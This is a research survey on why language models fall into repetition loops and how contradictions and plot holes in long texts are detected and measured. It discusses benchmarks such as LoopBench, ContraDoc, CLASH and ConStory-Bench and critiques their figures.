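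Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers that the researchers had used to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, the same edit only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4, and three of those four hadn't occurred before the edit. Across four Gemma models, larger edits reduced the number of loops in 384 new answers from 46 to 12. However, in one of the models, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size. The neurons that ranked as most important also changed from one loop to the next, even for the same prompt. The researchers don't claim to have found a general loop circuit, and their results are evidence against a simple one.

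### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less of a problem as models grew and their instruction data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. These models may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, full of restatements, revisions and new attempts.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Several of the models were "students", trained on the written reasoning of a larger "teacher" model. Under greedy decoding, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher, so most of the student's loops must come from something it failed to learn. The student also looped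 more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

These figures use the strict 30-gram criterion for loops. Under a looser criterion, a 10-gram that occurs 10 times, the teacher's rate would be 49% instead of 4%. The researchers read answers that only the looser criterion had flagged and found that nearly all were harmless, such as those that repeated an algebraic expression many times in their working.

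In one problem, twelve letters are paired at random into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the last word alphabetically contains G. The student counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly wrote that each word consists of its two letters in order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's five did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. A model judge found a useful idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

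Pipis and colleagues explain this with a short piece of mathematics, their Proposition 3.1. Suppose the teacher, at a difficult point, makes progress with probability 1 − p and takes an easy step back, such as restating the problem, with probability p. The right way to make progress depends on the situation. There are n equally common situations, each with its own right step, and the student can't tell them apart. It therefore has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training maximises the average log-probability of the teacher's choices:

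p log q₀ + ((1 − p) ÷ n) ∑ log qᵢ, with i running from 1 to n

Because the probabilities must add up to one, the formula is at its maximum when each probability equals its weight. This gives q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) ÷ n.

If p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher chooses the right hard step with probability 0.7 and the easy step with probability 0.3. The student can't tell the five situations apart, so it splits the 0.7 evenly among five hard steps, giving each 0.14, while the easy step keeps its 0.3. The student still gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, but the easy step is now the most probable single option, so greedy decoding takes it every time. This happens when n exceeds (1 − p) ÷ p, which is 2.33 here, so three indistinguishable situations are enough.

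Temperature changes the result a great deal. These figures follow from the rule for temperature, applied to the student's six probabilities:

| Temperature | Chance of the easy step | Chance of each hard step | Chance of ten easy steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.000006 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the probabilities stay the same however often the model has stepped back. With self-reinforcement, later steps back become more likely, so real loops should be harder to leave than the table suggests. Raising the temperature makes the student try more of the hard steps but doesn't teach it which one is right.

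To test the idea, the researchers trained small networks on a kind of maze. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the training examples, the walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The correct branch is hard to learn, and everything else is easy. As the proposition predicts, the network under greedy decoding often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although picking a branch at random would give 20%. When the branches were shorter, which makes the right one easier to learn, the loops disappeared. (These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper had a technical error in the training of the small networks, which did not affect the results on published models.)

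The maze also produced loops when no step was hard. In another version, the walkers in the training examples chose a branch at random and returned to the start if it was wrong. The network learned to give each branch roughly the right probability of 0.2, but its small errors tended to favour the same branches on every visit. Under greedy decoding, it entered the branch it favoured most almost 12 times on average and found the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% under random sampling. A reasoning model can get stuck in a similar way. On one AIME problem, the student reached a contradiction, started again, and repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times.

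The proposition explains how a loop can start, which the self-reinforcement account doesn't. How much it explains in practice is less clear, because nobody can list all the possible next steps in a real piece of reasoning and measure their probabilities. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models also behaved differently from the others in the study, looping more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now write it down.

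### LoopBench and the attention account

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops. Three of the seven kinds of task are long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and the other four include logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers distinguish statement loops, in which sentences recur, from numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens.

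The rates at the middle setting (a temperature of 0.6 for open models and default settings for closed ones) ranged from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning on to 62% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Statement loops occurred in 4% to 45% of answers by open reasoning models, but in under 3% of those by base and instruction-tuned models. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model.

The high rates are weak evidence of how often models loop in ordinary use. On AIME problems, the same models at the same settings looped in 0% to 10% of cases. Some of LoopBench's tasks are also defective, judging by the examples in the paper. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would count as looping for giving it. Another asks for a path through a grid from a point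 whose coordinates add up to 0 to one where they add up to 36, and forbids all points in between whose sum is divisible by three. This is impossible because every move changes the sum by one, so any path would have to cross a point with the sum 3. A model that loops on this task is failing to recognise that it's impossible, which is a real fault but a different one from losing track of a solvable problem.

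The benchmark is more useful for studying how loops develop. In the two models that Duan and colleagues examined closely, entropy fell almost to zero when a loop began. In statement loops, the model restated the same few ideas in different words for dozens of sentences before it began repeating exact wording, and many of those sentences began with "Wait" or "But". A detector that monitored the network's internal state predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before the exact repetition started, but it also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal answers. These findings fit the account by Pipis and colleagues, in which a model that can't find the next step falls back on an easy one.

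Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to how models distribute attention. When a model predicts the next token, most of the attention goes to the very first tokens of the context and to the latest ones (here, the last 128). They call this pattern V-shaped. It does no harm in normal text, but once the latest tokens are all copies of one passage, most of the attention goes to copies, so each new copy makes another more likely.

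Of the explanations for loops, the idea that attention to nearby copies keeps the loop going is the closest to shallow contextual modelling, because nearby text draws attention away from the rest. But the evidence is correlational. Attention to the copies rises during a loop, and it would presumably also rise if something else kept the loop going. The researchers did not change the attention pattern to see whether the loop would stop.

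### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation with size. In Duan and colleagues' example, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped in 15% of LoopBench answers, while QwQ-32B, with four times as many parameters, looped in 30%. But the two models also differ in training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Comparing models of different sizes within one family is a better test.

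*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, allows such a comparison over a much wider range. The developers fine-tuned six models with nearly the same recipe and measured loops in 9,183 answers per model, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.6. The table gives their rates for the dense models and the largest one, next to those of the other two studies:

| Models | Tasks | Parameters, in billions | Loop rate, % |
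|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen (Pipis and colleagues) | AIME, greedy | 1.5 / 7 / 32 | 76 / 49 / 37 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, all loops | 7 / 14 / 32 | 62 / 56 / 50 |
| Qwen3 (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, statement loops | 8 / 14 / 32 | 10 / 5 / 4 |
| Qwen3 (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, numerical loops | 8 / 14 / 32 | 19 / 22 / 26 |
| Jais 3 after fine-tuning | Mathematics, code and chat | 0.9 / 3.7 / 7 / 32 / 375 | 31 / 16 / 14 / 7 / 5 |

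Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears in this table. In both, larger models fall into loops of sentences less often. In the Qwen3 family, however, numerical loops become more common with size, which cancels out the improvement in the total. The decoding settings don't explain the difference. Duan and colleagues used a higher temperature and a mild penalty on repeated tokens, but when they lowered the temperature to 0.1, larger Qwen3 models still didn't loop less overall.

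The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. AIME problems require insight, and larger models find more ways to approach them. Writing out hundreds of digits depends more on continuing a long calculation, and perhaps larger models are more likely to keep going where a smaller one would stop early. No one has tested this. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models on failed AIME problems, using a broader definition that counts every return to a step the model had already rejected.

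### Loop rates in models of 2026

The Jais 3 models in the table were not yet finished. Their developers later used a method that Liquid AI, a company that makes small language models, had published in July 2026 in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. A program finds the token at which a loop begins, often an inconspicuous word such as "the", "So" or "Wait". Further training then lowers the probability of that token at that point and raises the probability of up to 20 plausible alternatives, while changing the rest of the model as little as possible. According to the company, this cut the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%.

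In the Jais 3 family, the average looping rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2%. After a final round of reinforcement learning, the six models looped in 0.2% to 1.1% of answers. The smallest model, which had looped most before, now looped least, so size no longer predicts looping in these models. The result also supports the view that the first step into a loop matters most, because the method changes only the choice at the start of a loop and still prevents most loops.

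These rates come from the developers' own tests on math problems, coding problems and chat requests, so they don't show how often a model would get stuck in a long story. The only closed models LoopBench covers are from 2025. Of these, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never looped on AIME or on a set of graduate-level science questions. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a 2026 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the word "are" over and over while reasoning. A reply describes this as a known issue that had also affected other models, but gives no rate.

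A model can also have a low loop rate and still fail to finish its answers. Lazaridis and colleagues applied Liquid AI's method to Qwen3.5-4B, and it removed the detected loops from all 181 answers that had contained one, but 113 of those answers still ran to the length limit. When the researchers edited the larger Gemma 4 models and allowed them longer answers, the models stopped repeating themselves word for word, but often kept correcting themselves when they couldn't recall a fact. One of them wrote "I am looping" while spending thousands of tokens trying to recall the title of a single television episode.

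## How are contradictions in a long text detected, and how reliable is the detection?

A program can find a loop by matching strings, but to find a contradiction it has to compare what the sentences mean. "Mara's brother taught her to swim" and "Mara grew up as an only child" contradict each other but have almost no words in common. "Mara locked the shed at six" and "Mara locked the shed at seven" differ by only one word, yet they can both be true if they describe different evenings.

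Most detectors build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Given "Mara locked the boat shed at six", the sentence "The shed has a lock" is entailed, "The shed stood open all evening" is a contradiction, and "It was raining" is neutral. Researchers train NLI classifiers on large collections of human-labeled sentence pairs. The classifier receives only the two sentences, so it treats them as describing the same situation. They usually do in the training data, where people wrote the second sentence in response to the first, but two sentences from a novel usually don't. For example, "The room was empty" and "Twelve guests sat down to dinner" are compatible if an hour passes between them.

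### From sentence pairs to whole texts

A text of n sentences contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 sentence pairs, so a story of 500 sentences has 124,750. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them as contradictions raises about 1,250 false alarms. If the story has five real contradictions and the classifier finds them all, only about one flag in 250 is correct. A story twice as long has about four times as many pairs.

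Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, ran this kind of check on short stories, half of which contained a planted plot hole. Their classifier had scored 91% on a standard NLI test, but when they applied it to every pair of sentences in a story, it told flawed stories from sound ones with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The stories average only 731 words, but even a 40-sentence story has 1,560 pairs if the classifier reads each pair in both orders. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of pairs and its errors were independent, about 96% of sound stories of that length would be flagged at least once.

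Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives an example: the Smiths always spend their winter holiday in the tropics, they ski every winter, and they take only one holiday a year. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three conflict. Detecting the conflict also requires knowing that people rarely ski in the tropics. Checking every group of three sentences in the 500-sentence story would take 20.7 million comparisons.

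*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger groups of claims can have the same problem. One of its constructions amounts to a ring of lamps, each on or off, where one claim about each neighbouring pair says whether the two lamps are in the same state or in different states. The claims are consistent only if the number of "different" claims is even. Switching any one claim between "same" and "different" therefore changes whether the whole set is consistent, so a judge that overlooks a single claim can only guess.

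### Methods of detection

One way to reduce the number of pairs is to check only the newest sentence. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, did this for conversations. Paid workers continued 17,713 existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted an earlier one, and these became the core of a dataset called DECODE. A classifier trained on DECODE pairs the last message uₙ with each earlier message uᵢ by the same speaker and keeps the highest probability of contradiction:

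score(uₙ) = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), over all earlier messages uᵢ by that speaker

The number of pairs now grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, although checking every message this way would still mean comparing all the pairs. The researchers also tested their detectors on 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended with the bot contradicting itself. On these conversations, comparing messages in pairs worked better than giving the classifier the whole conversation at once. In one dialogue, the bot introduced itself as a stay-at-home mother and then said it had no children yet. Comparing pairs misses some contradictions because it ignores what the other speaker said. If someone answers "Yes" to "Are you married?" and later "Yes" to "Are you single?", the classifier receives two identical answers without the questions.

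In 2023, Mündler and colleagues tested for contradictions by having a model write a sentence, then write another about the same matter from the same context. A model judge compared the two. By this test, ChatGPT contradicted itself in 17.7% of its sentences. The second statement was never part of the text, so a reader would not necessarily find contradictions that often. The test mainly detects guessing. A model that doesn't know when a minor painter was born may give a different year each time. The result means less in fiction, because an author may choose any birthplace for a character as long as the rest of the story agrees.

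Another approach for long documents is to list the individual claims and compare only those that could plausibly conflict. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, applied a version of this to collections of workplace policies. One collection, from a local government, has 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.54 million pairs. A clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" is unclear on its own, so a language model adds a sentence saying what it covers and who it applies to. The model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. For each clause, the program then uses embeddings to find the 25 real clauses that most resemble both the original and the imaginary one.

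This leaves about 31,000 pairs, or 2% of the total. A small model narrows these to 490 suspicious pairs. A larger model then reads each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after each clause. The later steps can't recover a contradiction that the search misses, but 92 of the 100 contradictions that the researchers had planted were still among the 490 pairs.

He et al. start from a list of claims and search for conflicts among any number of them. A language model, acting as judge, checks whether the whole set is consistent. If it isn't, the program splits the set and tests the parts, keeping one part as background while it searches the other, in case the conflict involves both. With a perfect judge, isolating a conflict of k claims among n takes on the order of k log n questions. For three claims among 500, that is a few dozen questions, compared with 20.7 million to check every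 group of three. Real judges are less reliable, because their answers can change from one run to the next or with the wording of the prompt, and can get worse as the number of claims grows.

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole text and ask it to find contradictions. This lets the model use the context and, in principle, avoids comparing every pair of passages separately. But a "yes" alone could be a lucky guess, so researchers increasingly require the model to quote the passages that contradict each other.

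### Tests of model judges

Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) showed in *CONTRADOC* how much difference the quotation makes. They collected 449 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories with one planted contradiction each, and 442 documents without one. GPT-4 wrote the contradictory sentences. A program added them to the text or replaced original sentences with them, rejecting edits that made the text less fluent, and people checked the result. The longest documents have about 2,200 tokens.

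When the four models in the study had to answer only yes or no, they were right 50% to 54% of the time. GPT-3.5 answered "no" almost every time. In a second task, a model had to quote its evidence whenever it answered "yes". The table gives the results for this second task. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the later results for GPT-4o. Some percentages are recalculated from the published figures to make them comparable.

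| Judge | Contradictory documents flagged | Sound documents flagged | Planted sentence found | F1 for yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95% | 98% | 14% | 0.65 |
| PaLM 2 | 83% | 76% | 34% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 6% | 36% | 0.54 |
| People (150 documents) | 36% | 13% | 27% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 40% | 54% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o, after reviewing its answer | 67% | 14% | 49% | 0.74 |

Llama 2 scored higher than GPT-4 on F1 only because it labeled nearly every document contradictory. It found the planted sentence less than half as often as GPT-4 did. The human score was also low, but only one person read each document, and Li and colleagues suggest that readers lose track of details in long texts.

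GPT-4 could identify more contradictions than it reported. When Li and colleagues told it that a document contained one and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, its choices included the planted contradiction 70% of the time, compared with 16% for random choices. Having five guesses made success more likely, but the prompt also removed the option of saying that nothing was wrong.

In this test, GPT-4 was better at finding contradictions between statements that were far apart. It found 89% of contradictions more than four sentences apart, 63% of those closer together and 51% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to the kinds of contradiction involved. GPT-4 found 88% of contradictions between numbers and 85% of plain negations, but only 50% of contradictions in emotion, such as a rescue team that searches for a boy worriedly in one version and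 happily in the other.

GPT-4o errs in the opposite direction from GPT-4, wrongly flagging 40% of the documents that had no contradiction. These false alarms matter more outside a benchmark, where contradictory documents may be rare. If one document in ten contained a contradiction, GPT-4o would flag 7.6% of all documents correctly and 35.9% wrongly, so about five out of six alarms would be false. If it were asked to review its answers, there would still be about two false alarms for every correct one.

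Judges that find one error also tend to miss a second. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of documents from the same dataset, so each new document contained two planted sentences. They asked GPT-4o the same question several times and pooled the quotations. It found 39% of all the planted sentences but found both in only 4.6% of documents, so it must have found exactly one in about 69%. If the two discoveries had been independent, it would have found both in about 15% of documents. A count based on a single reading may therefore greatly underestimate how many contradictions a text contains.

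The researchers addressed this by deleting the quoted sentences and asking the judge again until it found nothing more. On the original documents, this raised the share of planted sentences found from 54% to 63%, but it also raised the average number of quoted sentences from 2.1 to 6.4. A final check to remove false evidence reduced the average to 2.3 and the share of planted sentences found to 57%.

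### Contradictions within and between documents

Gokul and colleagues tested how well models detect contradictions in sets of documents like those a search system might retrieve. In 1,167 sets, they planted contradictions within one document, between two, or among three. Contradictions within one document were the hardest to detect, with accuracies from 0.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 45.6% for Claude 3 Sonnet. For contradictions between two documents, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest accuracy, at 89.3%.

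This result suggests that models would struggle to detect self-contradiction in novels, but it may not generalise. The prompt asked whether "the documents" contained conflicting information, so a model might have compared the documents with each other instead of checking each one for contradictions. The contradictions were often blatant. One text states that a basketball player made it into a list of top scorers on a certain date and, in the next sentence, that he didn't.

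The labels are doubtful too. Two annotators checked 40 supposed three-document contradictions and recognised only 17. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but in one published example the first two documents are identical and the third is compatible with them.

The newer results from *CLASH* show the opposite. On the local government's policies, the models found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. For the contradictions between documents, Sami and colleagues had rewritten the second clause in the vocabulary of the other document, so the two clauses shared few words. How the contradictions were made probably affects detection more than whether they cross a document boundary.

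*CLASH* also tests a more recent model, GPT-5.1, with and without context. Given the 490 shortlisted pairs without the surrounding text, GPT-5.1 found 81 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With five clauses of context on either side, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. The context often showed that an apparent conflict was a general rule followed by its exception. A standard NLI classifier found 62 on the same pairs and raised 41 false alarms. It missed nearly all conflicts about deadlines or who has the final say.

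Giving a model each policy document whole worked much worse. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the contradictions within documents this way, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were real. The verifying model also did worse with search tools, reaching an F1 score of 0.69 at best, compared with 0.84 when it just read the neighbouring clauses.

These scores somewhat overstate how reliable the detectors are. The researchers didn't count it as a false alarm when a detector paired a planted clause with the wrong clause. The test texts were also policies, which state their rules one clause at a time, while a novel may establish a fact through a gesture or a line of dialogue.

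### Plot holes

The stories in *Finding Flawed Fictions* are a better test for fiction. To make a plot hole, a model divides a human-written story into three acts and picks a fact from the first, such as a character being lame. It then rewrites the story as if that fact were false. The flawed version joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Human annotators checked about 300 of these stories and accepted 207, which went into the benchmark with 207 unaltered stories.

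The judge must say whether the story has a plot hole and, if so, quote a sentence containing the error and a sentence it contradicts. Its location score is the share of stories for which its whole answer is correct. Always answering "no error" scores about 0.50, because about half the stories have no plot hole. The longer stories average 2,703 words.

| Judge | Short stories, accuracy | Short stories, location | Longer stories, accuracy | Longer stories, location |
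|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI on all pairs | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

The best model matched the nine students who took the test when the stories were short, but on the longer ones its accuracy fell to 0.56, slightly above guessing. Its location score on those was well below that of a judge that never reports an error. Length may not fully explain the drop, since ContraDoc showed no clear effect of length. A fairy tale of 2,700 words is longer than anything in ContraDoc, but it also has more events and changes of circumstance that a judge can misread.

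Longer reasoning rarely helped. Raising o1's effort from low to high lowered its accuracy on the short stories from 0.71 to 0.69, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 0.66 to 0.73 when it could reason before answering. According to Sclar and colleagues, reasoning models often made a wrong guess and kept building on it. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how well the best judges of late 2026 perform.

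### Planted errors and natural ones

Nearly all these tests use planted errors, because planting is the easiest way to know the right answer. A review of 46 studies of conflicts in regulations, cited in *CLASH*, found that 87% of the cases were artificial. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their planted sentences don't always resemble human mistakes.

Inserted contradictions may resemble the mistakes of language models even less. In ContraDoc, one sentence is wrong and the rest of the document still supports the original fact. A model that gives Mara a brother by mistake may include him in later scenes, so many sentences may support each version of her family. Plot holes made by rewriting a story's later acts are closer to this. But the checks that make a benchmark trustworthy also remove doubtful cases, such as a character who seems to know something a little too early, and a real manuscript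 may have many of these.

Natural errors can also be omissions. In one fairy tale that Sclar and colleagues had models summarise, a dragon is in the middle of a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the brothers, so the dragon is asleep and then chasing the prince, with nothing to wake him. Each sentence in the summary is consistent with the original, but together they no longer make sense.

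In *CLASH*, Sami and colleagues looked for natural contradictions as well as planted ones, searching university regulations and a US Defense Department personnel manual. They confirmed three in the regulations and two, out of 30 candidates, in the manual. For example, one university rule says that employees without permanent status can be dismissed with no right to file a grievance, while another lets them file one if a regulation was wrongly applied. Nobody knows how many contradictions the system missed, since no complete list exists.

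### Deliberate contradictions

In fiction, a detector also has to recognise contradictions that are part of the story. Sclar and colleagues found that models reported a plot hole when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be kind. The models also treated magic in fairy tales as a logical error, lost track of which characters were alive, and read the rules of a story too literally. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected that a character who "will not try any suit more than once" went on to try several different suits. People rarely made these mistakes. They mostly overlooked details, so they raised fewer false alarms than the models but missed more errors.

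Better NLI alone wouldn't solve this. A classifier is correct to label the lying witness's claim to have been in Lisbon as contradicting the hotel register. To determine that the story is still consistent, the detector has to track who made each statement and whether the story presents it as true.

The problem also affects measurements of generated stories. Sclar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check by the same model, to look for plot holes in modern retellings of fairy tales. It flagged 14% of the human originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. They concluded that models introduce plot holes, and some of the increase is probably real. In one error they describe, a horse talks to its owner in a modern setting and nobody is surprised. That would be a fault in a realistic story, but an author of magical realism could do it on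 purpose. Because leftover magic looks more like an error in a modern setting, human-written retellings would be a fairer comparison than the original tales.

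## How often do current models contradict themselves, and do errors multiply with length?

Sclar and colleagues counted plot holes in fairy tales retold by two small models from 2024. For longer stories by stronger models, the main source is ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*.

### ConStory-Bench and its checker

The benchmark has 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Li and colleagues collected stories and writing requests from seven public datasets and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn them into prompts. Of these prompts, 751 give little more than a premise, such as a dog used to table scraps that has to go on a strict diet. Another 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 give a beginning and an ending to connect.

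A program called ConStory-Checker, which also uses o4-mini, then searches each story for 19 types of error in five categories. The model reads the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might conflict. It then compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, the program records both quotations, their exact positions, the type of error and the reason for the label. In one story, it found a character whose eyes were blue in the sixth paragraph and emerald in the seventeenth.

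Longer stories offer more chances for error, so Li and colleagues divide the number of errors by the length. The result is the consistency error density, or CED:

CED = errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000)

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a CED of 2.5, and a model's score is the average over its stories. However, according to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), the published code counts how many of the 19 types of contradiction occur at least once in a story, rather than every contradiction. If a character's eyes change colour and his scar moves to the other cheek, that counts as one error, because both are mismatches of appearance. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes the measure the same way.

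| Model | CED | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

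(Another table in the paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a CED of 0.302 and an average of 5,091 words.)

The checker reported about one error in every eleven stories by GPT-5, and the same rate per story for GPT-4o, whose stories were a seventh as long. GPT-4o wrote about 1,200 words when the prompt asked for at least 8,000, and a story that short has little room for distant scenes to conflict. *ConWriter* (2026) therefore recommends considering output length when interpreting a low CED.

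Short stories can also make a model look worse than it is. A single error in a 500-word story gives that story a CED of 20, which can raise the model's average a lot. Dividing all of LongAlign-13B's errors by all its words would give a score of about 1.2 errors per 10,000 words instead of 3.7. The table therefore doesn't reliably rank the weaker models.

Li and colleagues also rank the models on each prompt by words ÷ (1 + errors), which favors complete stories. Sonnet 4.5 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure, even though Sonnet's CED is higher. The formula gives long stories an advantage, since a 9,000-word story with one error ties with a 4,500-word story with none.

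### Types and positions of errors

Most of the errors involve wrong details or a confused timeline:

| Category | What it covers | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, numbers | 0.061 | 0.132 | 0.224 |
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, people in two places at once, missing or illogical causes, abandoned plot threads | 0.024 | 0.108 | 0.128 |
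| World and setting | The story's own rules, social norms, geography | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| Characters | Memory, knowledge, skills, forgotten abilities | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Narration and style | Perspective, tone, changes of style | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

Most models made more errors when they invented a story from a premise than when they continued an existing opening. Sonnet 4.5 had a CED of 0.67 for premises and 0.39 for openings. GPT-5 did worst at connecting a given beginning to a given ending, with a CED of 0.19.

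Li and colleagues report that contradictions tend to appear around the middle of a story. They give average positions for seven types of error. In six of these, the contradiction comes 34% to 49% of the way through, while switches of perspective average 12%. An average near the middle doesn't prove that errors cluster there, because errors spread evenly over a story would average 50%. But if stories got steadily worse as they went on, the average should lie beyond the middle, and it doesn't. (The checker may also be less thorough towards the end of a story, which would lower the average.)

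The distance between a fact and its contradiction was largest for geography, at 31% of the story's length, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. It was only 5%, or about 450 words, for switches of perspective, such as from "I" to "she".

Li and colleagues also measured entropy in stories by two open Qwen3 models. It averaged 1.28 bits per token for both models in passages with errors, compared with 1.07 and 1.14 bits in whole stories. They conclude that models make these errors when they are uncertain, and suggest using high entropy as a warning sign. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because sentences with errors often contain a name, a date or a colour, and such words are hard to predict even when they are right. Correct sentences with the same kinds of detail would have been a better baseline than whole stories.

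### Testing the checker

To test ConStory-Checker, Li and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 from each of five categories. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of which were planted. Its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 0.884. Its recall, the share of planted errors that it found, was 0.55. Recall was lowest for narration and style, at 0.35.

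Two professional web novelists searched the same stories. They found 17.1% of the errors according to the paper's text, but an average of 13.9% according to its table. The checker found more than three times as many by either figure. But the writers earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their results probably reflect fast reading more than what a careful editor could find.

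The high precision doesn't carry over to the main results, because each test story contained five planted errors for the checker to find. It still raised 72 false alarms, or 0.36 per story. That rate is about equal to the total number of errors it reported per story for Sonnet 4.5, and four times the number for GPT-5. Some of the 72 may have been real errors that the Qwen model made unintentionally. Even so, false alarms could account for many of the errors reported in the best models' stories, and the planted test can't show how many.

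The paper prints five detections as examples, and three of them look doubtful. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since a decade before the millennium and later says it has been "about six years". The checker flagged a conflict between ten years and six, but both statements are true if the scene takes place in 1996. In another, a narrator who lives beneath a ruined opera house recalls a night when it was full of life. The checker flagged this as a contradiction, but the building could have been full before it fell into ruin. In the third, a first-person narrator describes a cabin in a sentence without the word "I". The checker classified that sentence as third-person narration and reported a switch from third person to first.

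### Newer models and other judges

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, ran 38 of the ConStory prompts on four newer models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. When the models wrote directly from the prompt, the CED was 0.520 for Sonnet 4.6 itself, 0.199 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.193 for GPT-5.4 and 0.067 for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5's stories were as long as requested, its score corresponds to two or three reported errors across all 38 stories, so one more or one fewer would change it considerably. Sonnet 4.6's score equals, to three decimal places, the one Li and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5, which may be a coincidence.

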